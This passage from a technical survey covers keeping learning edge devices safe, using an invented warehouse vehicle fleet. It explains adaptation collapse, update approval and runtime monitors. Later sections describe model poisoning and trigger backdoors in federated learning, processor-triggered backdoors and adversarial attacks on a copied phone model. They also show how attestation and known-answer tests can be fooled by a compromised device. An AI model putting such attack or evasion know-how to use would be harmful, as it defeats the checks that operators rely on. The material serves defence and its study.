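Later work has improved on this. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when they see signs of collapse, and usually only the layers nearest the output. Their warning sign needs no labels. They average the scores over a batch of images, convert them into class probabilities $\hat p_c$, and compute

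$$C = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c.$$

With two classes, $C$ is −0.69 for an even split and −0.06 when one class has 99%. A reset occurs when $C$ rises above its running average. The table shows accuracy on the hardest version of a benchmark in which distortions such as noise and blur slowly replace one another. The unadapted model scored 1.3%.

| Adaptation method | No added resets | Fixed full resets (RDumb) | Method of Lim and colleagues |
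|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0.3% | 9.8% | 17.1% |
| EATA | 0.8% | 11.1% | 16.2% |
| ROID | 12.5% | 15.4% | 22.2% |

The last column also includes a penalty that helps the model recover useful knowledge after a reset. Even the best result is wrong on more than three images in four, so it is progress against collapse but would be useless for detecting people. On the easiest version, ROID reached about 50% with or without fixed resets.

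Good short-term results don't predict long-term stability. With a different type of network, a method called REM had the highest accuracy on the medium version, at 58.0%. On the hardest version, its accuracy fell to 11.0%, below the unadapted model's 14.8%.

A related idea uses two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, produces the pseudo-labels, and the other, the student, learns from them. The teacher then follows the student slowly. After step $n$, its weights are

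$$\theta^t_n = \beta\,\theta^t_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^s_n,$$

where $\theta^s_n$ are the student's weights and $\beta$ is often 0.999. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show that this only delays collapse. The original weights' share of the teacher after $n$ steps is $\beta^n$. That is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000, which a device that learned from each of 10 images a second would reach in 17 minutes. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their errors.

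Their remedy is to freeze the teacher. In one experiment, the unadapted model's accuracy was 18.0%. With a slowly updated teacher, the student reached 27.3% on a single pass through a series of distorted images but averaged 7.9% when the series repeated 20 times. With a frozen teacher, it reached 28.8% on the single pass and 31.3% over the 20 repeats. In another test, an even slower teacher, with $\beta = 0.9999$, did better than the frozen one over 20 repeats but fell well below it by 100 repeats.

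These benchmarks use artificial distortions, so they don't show how soon a real vehicle's detector would collapse. A frozen teacher also passes on its own errors. In the invented fleet, it would keep labelling the person in the white coat as "no person".

### Poisoned updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the devices in a fleet train a shared model without sharing their images, but the server has to rely on training it can't inspect. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading training examples, from model poisoning, in which an attacker alters the parameter changes that a device sends.

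Averaging offers little protection against model poisoning, because an attacker can enlarge a change to offset the averaging. To lower a shared weight by 0.2 when 1,000 vehicles take part, one compromised vehicle can send a change of −200. If the server limits each vehicle's change to 0.05, that vehicle can move the average by at most 0.00005 per round. The attacker would then need more vehicles, more rounds or changes that look normal. Wingarz and colleagues report attacks that succeed against averaging rules designed to resist malicious participants.

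A backdoor is harder to find. It makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker, so the shared model can pass every ordinary test. Some privacy methods can make inspection even harder because they combine the changes without revealing any single vehicle's contribution to the server. For very small devices, *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) lists both support for federated learning and the security of wireless updates as research gaps.

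On-device learning limits such an attack to one vehicle, but an attacker may not need to hack anything. Someone who repeatedly hangs vests in the aisles could teach a vehicle to ignore vests.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

In the two-feature example, the half-hidden person had a score of 0.6 and the vehicle needed 0.5 to stop. If each weight may move by at most $r$ from its original value, the score for that image can fall by at most $(1 + 0.2)r$. The vehicle will always stop for this person if

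$$0.6 - 1.2r \ge 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad r \le 0.083.$$

With a limit of 0.08, vehicle B's first weight falls only to 0.42. The empty vest now scores 0.42, so the vehicle correctly ignores it, and the half-hidden person scores 0.52, so the vehicle still stops.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, extend this idea to neural networks. They search for a large region $T$ around the original parameters in which every possible model keeps its average error on the old task below a limit:

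$$\text{for all } \theta' \in T: \quad \text{average error of } \theta' \le \delta.$$

Any training method can then produce an update. If the new parameters lie outside the region, the device moves them to the nearest point inside it. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data, so it holds even if that data is poisoned. In tests on image and text classifiers, this approach prevented forgetting at least as well as methods without guarantees.

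The guarantee covers only average error, so an updated model could fail on every image of a kneeling person if such images are rare. It also rests on a finite sample of the old task, so it holds only with a stated probability. It does not cover performance under the new conditions. *SafeAdapt* (2026) uses such regions for learned control policies and notes that the interval bounds behind them become looser in deeper networks, which leaves less room to learn.

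### A control procedure and its weak points

Before a learned change can control the vehicle, it should pass through several gates. Each can let a bad update through.

1. Limit which parameters may change and by how much. Training only the last layer is a simple way to start. The limit protects only the cases used to set it. With its first weight at 0.42, vehicle B would drive past a person of whom only the vest is visible, because nobody protected that case.

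2. Train a shadow copy while the approved model keeps control. The shadow copy can process the same images without affecting the vehicle, which shows where the two disagree. If its labels were wrong, however, it may look like an improvement by those same labels. Training also competes for memory and processor time, so the engineer has to measure the approved model's timing while it runs.

3. Test the shadow copy on protected cases stored on the device. A thousand colour images of 224 by 224 pixels take about 150 MB. If only the last layer changes, the device can store 512 features per image instead, or about 2 MB in total. Stored features bypass the camera, though, so they can't show whether the model copes with a worn sensor. Small sets also prove little. Ellis's system holds back three images per class by default, or nine in all, and a model that gets all nine right could still have an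 error rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence.

4. Approve or reject the update by a rule written in advance. Suppose the rule compares each update only with the previous version and allows accuracy to fall by half a percentage point. Ten approved updates could then cost 5 points. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this gradual decline "bio-creep" and found that it occurred regularly in simulations of approval policies without error guarantees. Comparing every update with the original release as well prevents this kind of drift on the measured cases.

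5. Keep the last approved version, signed so that the device can detect tampering, and return to it if problems appear. Rollback has to clear the training buffer too, or the device may learn the same mistake again. The start-up order also matters. Ellis's board loads weights from a memory card ahead of those built into its program, which is convenient for experiments. On a vehicle, it would bring a bad update back at every restart until someone removed the file.

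6. Compare devices across the fleet. Every vehicle can run the same stored cases and report its answers, which for 200 yes-or-no decisions take only 25 bytes. A vehicle that differs from the rest needs attention. But if new lighting misleads all the vehicles in the same way, they will agree with one another and all be wrong, so the comparison should include the original model.

### Using one test set too often

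The protected cases become less informative each time the device uses them. Suppose a vehicle stores 200 independent cases and accepts an update only if it gets them all right. An update that fails on 1% of such scenes still passes with probability

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

If each of the 1,000 vehicles in the hypothetical fleet proposed one update this bad, about 134 would install it. A vehicle that tried 20 such updates would have a 94% chance of accepting at least one, assuming each is accepted or rejected independently.

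The problem gets worse if test results influence later updates. A developer who sees which cases failed can adjust the next model until it passes those cases without improving elsewhere. An automatic routine that keeps training until the test passes has the same effect without anyone intending it.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), four of whose six authors worked at the FDA, proposes a way to guard against approving bad updates when medical software is repeatedly tested on the same data. The developer is told only whether each update passed, which limits what they can learn about the test data. Each result can still lead the developer to a different next model, so $T$ updates involve $2^T - 1$ possible models, or 1,023 for ten updates. To keep the overall chance of approving an unacceptable update below 5%, the simplest correction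 would allow each test only about a 0.005% chance of that error, and many good updates would fail. The paper's methods accept substantially more good updates with the same protection by using the similarity between successive models and carrying over unused error allowance after an approval.

This defence assumes that the test data still represents the conditions of use. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier error guarantees hold only while the distribution of the data stays constant. But a device usually adapts because conditions have changed. Fresh, correctly labelled cases are then needed to show that it handles the new conditions, since the protected cases can show only that it still handles the old ones.

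### When to adapt and when to freeze

Some devices would be much less useful if they couldn't adapt. Pressure and motion sensors drift with age and temperature, so a correction set at the factory eventually becomes wrong. A voice-controlled device may need to adjust to the noise of a particular room. Signals from the heart, muscles and brain differ between patients, and muscle signals change whenever someone reattaches the electrodes. Pavan and colleagues found working systems for all of these, but sensor calibration was the only real-world application in which a device kept adjusting to continually changing conditions.

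Calibration is a favourable case for adaptation because the device can sometimes check its output against a trusted reference. A pressure sensor may need to learn only a few correction values, and an engineer can use the physics to set limits on them. If a correction reaches its limit, the device can signal that it needs maintenance. Adaptation is also easier to justify when changes differ from device to device, when they happen faster than the developer could respond, and when a wrong answer does little harm before someone notices.

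Freezing the model is the better choice when labels are unreliable, when dangerous errors are too rare for a small test set to reveal, or when a central update can arrive in time. It also lets developers pool test evidence from all the devices and lets an investigator replay an accident with the exact model that was running. Pavan and colleagues acknowledge that if conditions stay constant, a developer can get the same improvement more reliably by collecting more data and retraining offline.

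In many applications, the model only needs to adapt once, during installation. Once it passes a supervised test, it can be frozen. This suits a medical device that a clinician fits to one patient, or a machine that stays in one factory. The model that runs is the one that was tested, but each installation needs its own test.

The invented fleet's person detector is a poor candidate for continuous learning. A vehicle that misses the person in the white coat usually gets no signal that the detector was wrong, and training the detector on its own output will reinforce the error. The operator would do better to freeze the detector, collect images of missed people from all 1,000 vehicles and retrain centrally. The vehicles could still adapt a few camera settings, such as brightness correction, as long as someone has tested the detector across the full range of those settings.

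## Detecting errors and falling back in operation

If the operator freezes the detector, its remaining errors persist until the next update. In the meantime, a runtime monitor is meant to catch them as they happen, and a fallback keeps the vehicle safe.

### The Simplex architecture

Many such designs follow the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering them. It has three parts:

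1. An advanced controller runs the machine in normal operation. It performs well, but nobody has shown that it is safe.
2. A simpler, trusted controller can bring the machine to a safe state and keep it there.
3. A switch monitors the machine and gives control to the trusted controller while recovery is still possible.

In the invented fleet, the advanced controller would be the driving software that uses the person detector, and the trusted controller could be a short program that only brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the trusted controller only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the advanced controller's job, so the braking program doesn't need to be able to deliver goods.

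The switch has to act before the danger is immediate. At each check, it calculates which states the machine could reach before the next check. If the trusted controller could not recover from any one of those states, the switch hands control to it immediately. The rule depends on the machine, so engineers have to design it for each application.

The range of states from which engineers can prove recovery limits how freely the advanced controller can act. If that range is small, the switch has to intervene early and often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a mobile robot that widens the range by having several trusted controllers and choosing the one that suits the situation.

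### When a warehouse vehicle has to brake

Suppose each vehicle in the invented fleet also has a laser scanner that measures the distance $D$ to the nearest object ahead, whatever the object is. The vehicle may continue only if

$$D > v\,(T_\text{sense} + T_\text{check} + T_\text{switch}) + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m.$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's top speed, 2 metres a second, and $a$ is its braking deceleration, 1 metre per second squared. The scan can be $T_\text{sense} = 0.1$ seconds old, the next check comes $T_\text{check} = 0.1$ seconds later, and switching and applying the brakes take $T_\text{switch} = 0.2$ seconds. The margin $m$ is 0.2 metres. The vehicle therefore needs

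$$2 \times 0.4 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1} + 0.2 = 3.0 \text{ metres}.$$

An engineer who forgot the delays would set the limit at 2.2 metres. In the worst case, the vehicle would travel 0.8 metres before braking and hit the object at about 1.1 metres a second, more than half its original speed.

The formula assumes that the object stands still. A person who walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres a second covers 3.6 metres in the 2.4 seconds it needs to stop, which raises the required distance to 6.6 metres. If the vehicle drove at half speed, 3.2 metres would be enough. If someone steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead, a vehicle at full speed can't stop in time, however good the switch is, so it has to slow down before it reaches places where people could be hidden.

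### Four kinds of monitor

The scanner check compares a measured quantity with a physical limit. Other monitors look for signs that the detector itself may be wrong.

| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Distance, speed or position against fixed bounds | Covers only hazards that engineers can measure and describe |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Whether an image resembles the training data | Familiar images can get wrong answers, and unusual ones can get right answers |
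| Uncertainty | The detector's scores or internal values | The detector can be wrong with a high score |
| Consistency over time | Whether objects vanish, jump or change type between images | An object the detector never finds causes no inconsistency |

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors for unfamiliar inputs, because they learn what is normal from training data and so have many of the same problems as the detector. Adelard also warns against treating a confidence value as a probability. Sometimes changing the surroundings is easier than building a monitor. For example, a warehouse operator could install more lamps instead of building a monitor to detect images that are too dark.

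### How many errors the monitors catch

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a small network that finds runways in images. By a strict standard for the position of the runway, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the planned range for landing. Another compared brightness, saturation and two other image properties with the training data, and the last compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections. The figures are percentages of all images:

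| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors caught largely different errors, so combining them helped. But to remove about half the errors, the combined monitors rejected 41% of all images, three quarters of which the network had got right. The researchers conclude that this makes the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

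They also added noise, blur and fog to the images. With mild noise, the image-property monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the internal-value monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. That monitor uses the network's own calculations, so the noise that caused the network's errors also affected the monitor.

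Missed objects are especially hard to catch because the detector may produce no box for them, leaving a monitor no score to check. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a trained monitor for a detector that finds road users in laser scans. The monitor summarises the detector's internal values over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. The detector missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car in 15.25% of the 6,019 test frames.

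| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor caught | False alarms on the other frames |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

Using several frames helped a little. A version that saw one frame at a time had 81.8% false alarms at the 95% setting. At the same setting, the multi-frame version would raise an alarm on about 788 of every 1,000 frames, and only 145 of those would contain a miss. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a miss from 15% to just 18%. A monitor based on the detector's confidence did worse than random guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence score in the frame.

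The final stage of their monitor takes only 0.16 milliseconds on a CPU, excluding the time to collect and summarise the internal values. The main obstacle is false alarms. They recommend using the monitor alongside other evidence, not as a safety mechanism by itself.

### Monitors after quantization

Quantization can change how many objects a detector misses at a given threshold. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) describes a ship detector for satellites, quantized for Versal embedded hardware. The quantized version gave lower scores to three quarters of the ships that both it and the original found, and it missed more ships at every threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.10 recovered most of them but added false alarms. Missed ships fell from 24% to 17% in one image mode and from 5% to 2% in the other, while the share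 of transmitted data wasted on false alarms rose from 17% to 28% and from 12% to 21%, respectively.

Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, found that the effect of quantization depends on the model. Converting a large road-scene detector to INT8 reduced the share of its detections that were correct from 71.8% to 54.6%, and the share of objects it found from 55.4% to about 42%. A smaller detector, trained to imitate the large one, raised fewer false alarms after conversion but found fewer objects (42.3%, down from 48.3%). These tests ran on a desktop graphics card. An engineer should set the monitor's thresholds using the quantized model and include images from difficult conditions. *Recti-Q* (2026) warns that simple quantization methods can look reliable on clean images, and argues for closer testing when conditions change.

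Disagreement between a quantized model and its full-precision original can also be a sign that the quantized model's answer is unreliable. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, ran FP32 and INT8 versions of four breast X-ray classifiers on the same images and flagged those where the outputs clearly differed. The INT8 version of one network, ResNet-50, was right on 30.1% of the flagged images and 70.8% of the rest. For all four networks, this method separated reliable from unreliable answers better than the INT8 model's own confidence did.

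The classifier has only two answers, however, so a clear difference usually means the versions chose opposite ones. The FP32 version was right on about 70% of the flagged images, so a device that can run both versions would do better to use the FP32 answer. The flag also misses most errors. The ResNet-50 results imply it caught 86 of 386, or 22%. Most of the others were presumably errors that both versions made.

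### Comparing redundant channels

Safety-critical systems often run the same function on two or more computers, called channels, and compare the results. A disagreement suggests that one channel is faulty, but healthy channels can also disagree when they run neural networks.

*Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) compares the top labels that one INT8 image classifier, with identical scales, gave for 1,000 images on several processors. Two processors that used the same integer kernels agreed on all 1,000 images, but pairs with different kernels agreed on only 958 to 965, although accuracy was about the same. At 10 images a second, a comparator that flagged every disagreement between such a pair would raise a false alarm about every two and a half seconds. Two copies of a person detector would probably disagree less often, because they have only two possible answers instead of 1,000.

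Shin attributes the differences mainly to how the kernels rescale and round the totals. Saturation might have contributed in the pairs with an older Intel processor, but two ARM processors also disagreed on 35 images. In earlier work, restricting the scales to powers of two had made two kernels agree on a single GPU, but Shin found that it reduced agreement between a Raspberry Pi and the Intel processor from 958 images to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded.

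The FP32 version gave the same labels on every pair. Shin calls these predictions bit-identical, but the comparison covered only labels. In the earlier ARM study, switching kernels changed the FP32 bytes but no labels, so a comparator that requires identical bytes would have raised an alarm on every image.

The table compares three comparators on invented scores. The tolerance is 0.05, and a score of at least 0.5 means "person".

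| Channel scores | Cause | Identical bytes | Within tolerance | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9300001 and 0.9299998 | Healthy rounding | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| 0.505 and 0.495 | Healthy rounding, close call | False alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | Dirty lens on one camera | Alarm | Alarm | Fault missed |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | Small fault in one channel | Alarm | Fault missed | Alarm |
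| 0.02 and 0.02 | Both miss the person in the white coat | Fault missed | Fault missed | Fault missed |

A tolerance check can reveal that a channel is getting worse before its decisions change. But the tolerance has to be larger than the normal differences between healthy channels, and the check misses any fault smaller than the tolerance, even one that changes the decision. Comparing decisions catches that change, but it raises false alarms when scores are close to the 0.5 threshold and misses the dirty lens until the score falls below it.

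The engineer can compare both the decisions and the scores. If the decisions differ, the vehicle treats the object as a person and slows down. If the scores repeatedly differ by more than the tolerance, the vehicle requests maintenance. Waiting for three disagreements in a row would remove many false alarms, but it would add 0.2 seconds, or 0.4 metres of travel at full speed, which the stopping condition has to include.

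Comparing a model's outputs with those of a second channel is particularly useful for catching gross faults that raise no error message. When Shin sent an already quantized classifier to a Qualcomm accelerator, the accelerator ignored the supplied scales and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, yet the model compiled and ran normally. A comparison would have revealed the fault within a few images.

### When the detector and the monitor fail together

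Suppose the hypothetical detector dangerously misses a person in one of every $10^4$ encounters, and a monitor misses 1% of those errors. If the monitor's misses are independent of what caused the error, both fail in

$$10^{-4} \times 0.01 = 10^{-6}$$

of encounters. Now suppose that 10% of the detector's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as glare in a camera they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The joint rate becomes

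$$10^{-4} \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 1.09 \times 10^{-5}.$$

In a million encounters, that is about 11 undetected failures instead of one. Even if the monitor caught every error in the other 90%, ten failures would remain, so improving it there would hardly help.

A detector and a learned monitor trained on similar data are likely to fail on the same inputs. If neither one's training data includes people in white coats against white shelves, both may classify the scene as an empty aisle. Using a different network design for the monitor would not add the missing examples to its training data.

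Separate data helps only partly, because some scenes are hard for any system. Suppose two detectors each fail once in $10^4$ encounters. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in $10^8$. But suppose that all their failures occur in hard scenes, which make up one encounter in 1,000, and that each detector fails in 10% of those. Even if chance alone decides which hard scenes each one misses, both fail in

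$$0.001 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-5}$$

of encounters, 1,000 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can feasibly test whether failures are independent to the degree such multiplication requires. They mention a crash in San Francisco in which a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged them several yards. It is doubtful that any developer's test set would have included that scene.

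*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or sensors over copies of the same system, to reduce shared failures. For the invented vehicles, a laser scanner is a better second channel than another camera network because it measures distance without having to recognise a person. The scanner and camera can still fail together if they share a power supply or computer, or if dust covers both.

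### A pedestrian detected for more than five seconds

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the timeline from the official investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board:

| Time before impact | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) |
| 5.2 s | Other (lidar) |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle (lidar) |
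| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other (lidar) |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle (lidar) |
| 1.5 s | Unknown (lidar) |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle (lidar) |

The sensors had detected the woman, but the software kept reclassifying her as it favoured different sensors and their labels changed. It therefore never worked out her path. A safety check that relied on the software's predicted paths would not have detected the impending collision.

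A consistency monitor could have reported the changing labels several seconds before impact. A guard that treats any solid object in the car's path as an obstacle would not have needed a label. The timeline doesn't show whether either safeguard would have prevented the death. That also depends on how early it would have braked, and whether it would have braked for harmless objects so often that the car was unusable.

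### Does a good monitor make trust in the model unnecessary?

For some functions, conventional systems can ensure safety almost on their own. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a set area. A conventional navigation system can track its position, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI at the boundary. Engineers can then show that the drone will stay inside the area without having to understand the AI that flies it.

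The argument fails if the monitor depends on what the model perceives. A program that checks every planned movement against a list of nearby people can't protect someone who is missing from the list. *RAMS* (2026) describes a similar problem on embedded boards that switch between smaller and larger detectors. One of its switching rules responds to people the current detector has found, so a missed person can't trigger the switch. To measure the effect of these misses, the experiments compare this rule with one that receives the true labels.

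A guard with its own simple sensors avoids this problem but covers fewer hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, many of which emergency braking would not prevent. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

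The fallback itself may be unsafe. A warehouse vehicle can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a patient can come to harm if an insulin pump stays off. Adelard notes that a conventional system usually can't do the AI's task, so a human will probably have to take over and will need enough time and information to act.

Needless stops can also cause harm. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis obstructed emergency responders. In the hypothetical fleet, a monitor that wrongly stopped a vehicle on one image in 10,000 would stop each vehicle 3.6 times an hour. Stopped vehicles could block an exit, and staff might be tempted to disable the monitor. Karjol and Hanna cite evidence that drivers lose trust in systems with too many false warnings and switch them off.

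A better detector reduces the number of times the fallback has to act. Nuclear plants similarly use a limitation system that acts before an emergency shutdown is needed. In the warehouse, the detector could slow the vehicle early and leave emergency braking to the scanner. The scanner would probably stop the vehicle for the person in the white coat, because it doesn't have to recognise them. But it can't distinguish a person about to step into the aisle from a box beside the aisle, so the vehicle still depends on the detector to slow down in time.

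## Protecting the model and recording what ran

Engineers design monitors and fallbacks assuming that the vehicle runs the detector they tested. Someone who gains access to a vehicle, or to the model before delivery, can make that assumption false. After an accident, investigators have to find out which model ran and what it calculated.

### What an attacker can reach

When a model runs on an edge device, the user already has its weights, as *TinyMLOps* (2022) points out. Stealing them from a data centre would require breaking into a server. Even a thief who can't read the weights on a device can feed the model thousands of inputs and train a copy on its outputs. A cloud provider might notice that many requests, but no one monitors requests to a device in the thief's possession.

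Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, describe four levels of attacker access. The weakest attacker can only choose inputs and watch outputs, such as a visitor who holds printed patterns up to a warehouse vehicle's camera. The second controls some of the software on the device. The third has captured a device and can read its storage, measure its power use and try to cause faults. The fourth has a laboratory and can open the chip. Isolating the model from other software doesn't necessarily stop the last two. The researchers cite two attacks that defeated the protected areas of Arm and Intel processors by misusing the chips' power controls.

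They treat the supply chain separately because many organisations may handle a model before it reaches the vehicle. If one of them alters the model before the official release, the vehicle will receive the altered model with a valid signature.

A stolen copy also makes other attacks easier. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, studied a Google service that detects nude images on Android phones so that the messaging app can blur them. They copied the model from a phone and used the copy to find invisible changes that made it misjudge images. The real app then blurred harmless photos altered in this way. They write that the same method can keep nude images from being blurred, but for ethical reasons they didn't illustrate it. The model's INT8 format didn't prevent the attack. Since Android phones share the model, the researchers conclude that the attack works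 on all of them.

The invented fleet has the same weakness, because a thief who studies one stolen vehicle learns how to fool all 1,000. Oesch and colleagues suggest giving devices different models but warn that an input that fools one model often fools others. Using different models would also split the test evidence among them. With ten detectors on 100 vehicles each, each detector would collect 200,000 hours a year and need 150 years to support a rate of $10^{-7}$.

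Research on attacks and research on defences emphasise different threats. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. About a third of the attack papers concerned misleading inputs, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defence papers dealt with theft. The search covered only work on mobile and edge devices, so it probably missed general defences against misleading inputs.

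### A model that misbehaves on one processor

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* shows that an attacker can alter a model so that, for a chosen image, it gives the right answer on one graphics processor and a wrong answer on another. The processor's own rounding acts as the trigger, so the image needs no sticker or other visible mark. Such a fault could stay hidden on the developer's computers and appear only in the field. An investigator who replayed the image in the laboratory would then get the correct answer.

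The experiments used three image classifiers on an Nvidia H100, an A100, an A100 running under virtualization, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For each pair of processors, the researchers made 100 attempts per classifier, each with a different random image. They report success in over 94% of attempts for every pair but one, though one classifier averaged 94% with a spread of 6 points, which suggests that a few pairs fell slightly below that. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an accuracy test would probably not have exposed them.

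The attack failed only on the pair of A100s running ResNet-18, which computed bit-identical results. With the other two classifiers, virtualization changed the arithmetic slightly, and the attack worked on the same pair.

The researchers also tried four defences. Adding faint noise to every input had little effect, but stronger noise quickly disabled the backdoors. Changing the batch size stopped nearly all of them in some cases and almost none in others. Running part of the calculation at lower precision left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working. Further training on clean data worked best. At most 6% of the backdoors survived one training step and under 1% survived three, but the operator would then have a new model to test.

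The study did not cover embedded processors, neural accelerators or INT8 models, so its success rates do not apply directly to a vehicle's board. But the exception holds for any hardware, because no model can behave differently on two boards that produce the same bytes for every input.

### Secure boot, signed updates and attestation

These three protections use digital signatures. The developer signs the hash of a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the file since.

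Secure boot applies this check each time the vehicle starts:

1. The processor first runs a small program from memory that nobody can rewrite.
2. This program checks the signature of the next program, the boot loader, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. The boot loader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the runtime, the model and the settings.

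For each update, the developer signs a manifest listing everything that affects the result. Oesch and colleagues include the model, its image preparation, the runtime, the accelerator's configuration and the allowed versions. If the developer signed only the model, an attacker could raise the stopping threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing the signed file. The vehicle checks the signature, recomputes each hash and refuses any version older than the one installed. Without the version check, an attacker could reinstall an old detector that has a known fault and a valid signature. The operator can return to an earlier model, but the developer must first sign it again under a new version number.

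Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested layered checks of this kind on a Raspberry Pi that receives signed packs of documents for a language model. Some changes needed signatures from several editors. The checks rejected all 12 attacks on the structure of an update. A separate check of the content mishandled one poisoned document and quarantined a harmless one.

Attestation lets a server check a vehicle from a distance. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, describe the usual exchange:

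1. The server sends the vehicle a random number.
2. A protected part of the vehicle's processor hashes the installed software and model. It signs the hash together with the random number, using a key that only this vehicle has.
3. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. The random number shows that the vehicle has not sent an old answer again.

The protected part has to compute the hash, because if an ordinary program reports it, malware can report the expected value instead. Oesch and colleagues add that measuring the main processor gives no information about an attached accelerator. If the altered model came through the official release, all three protections will accept it. The main remaining defence is to send the vehicle test images with known answers, but these can't cover every trigger, and a compromised device may recognise them and answer correctly.

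### From the loaded file to the computed answer

Even perfect attestation describes only what a device has installed. Kiri and colleagues write that it offers no guarantee "over what the device subsequently computes". A device can depart from its installed model without an attack. For example, the Qualcomm accelerator in Shin's tests received a correct model but ignored its INT8 scales. An attacker could also leave the model file unchanged and alter the detector's score from 0.93 to 0.07 before it reaches the brakes.

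Proof of execution closes more of this gap. The server specifies a routine and sends a random number. The device runs the routine while the protected part of the processor monitors for interference and aborts if it detects any. If the routine finishes, the protected part signs a statement that links the random number, the code, any input from the server and the output.

Kiri and colleagues built such a system on a microcontroller board. The protected routine reads the camera itself, so malware can't substitute a stored picture, and the server can check the proof without seeing the image. The system added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time, which implies that a run took about 1.2 seconds. The design is for single-core microcontrollers and relies on the model's provider to write the routine correctly. It does not address physical attacks such as fault injection.

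Cryptographic proofs serve the same purpose but rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to stop someone from passing off a false output as the model's. According to *TAO*, proofs that cover every operation remain orders of magnitude too slow for realistic floating-point models.

None of these methods shows that the answer is right. In the white-coat scene, a valid proof would confirm only that the approved detector ran on the image and detected nobody.

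### Exact replay

A verifier can also check an answer by rerunning the computation. If the computation is repeatable, the verifier can require the two outputs to match byte for byte, which exposes even a tiny manipulation.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how often exact replay is possible for models that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) for search. They used a Raspberry Pi, a desktop computer and an Apple laptop. No pipeline produced identical bytes under all the conditions tested. On one x86 machine, ONNX Runtime's FP32 results did not change with batch size, but they differed from those on an ARM processor by up to about two ten-millionths. Repeated runs with the same settings matched in the tests that checked this. Exact replay is therefore realistic if the verifier has the same type of board and knows the settings, or if the model uses integer arithmetic that gives the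 same results across boards.

### A tolerance leaves room for manipulation

Without repeatable results, the verifier has to accept small differences, and an attacker can hide a change inside them. The same study measured how much this matters in search, where the system turns a question into a vector and picks the document whose vector points in the most similar direction. To save time, a small device may receive the document vectors already computed, in a signed pack. The signature shows who published the vectors, but not that they match the text.

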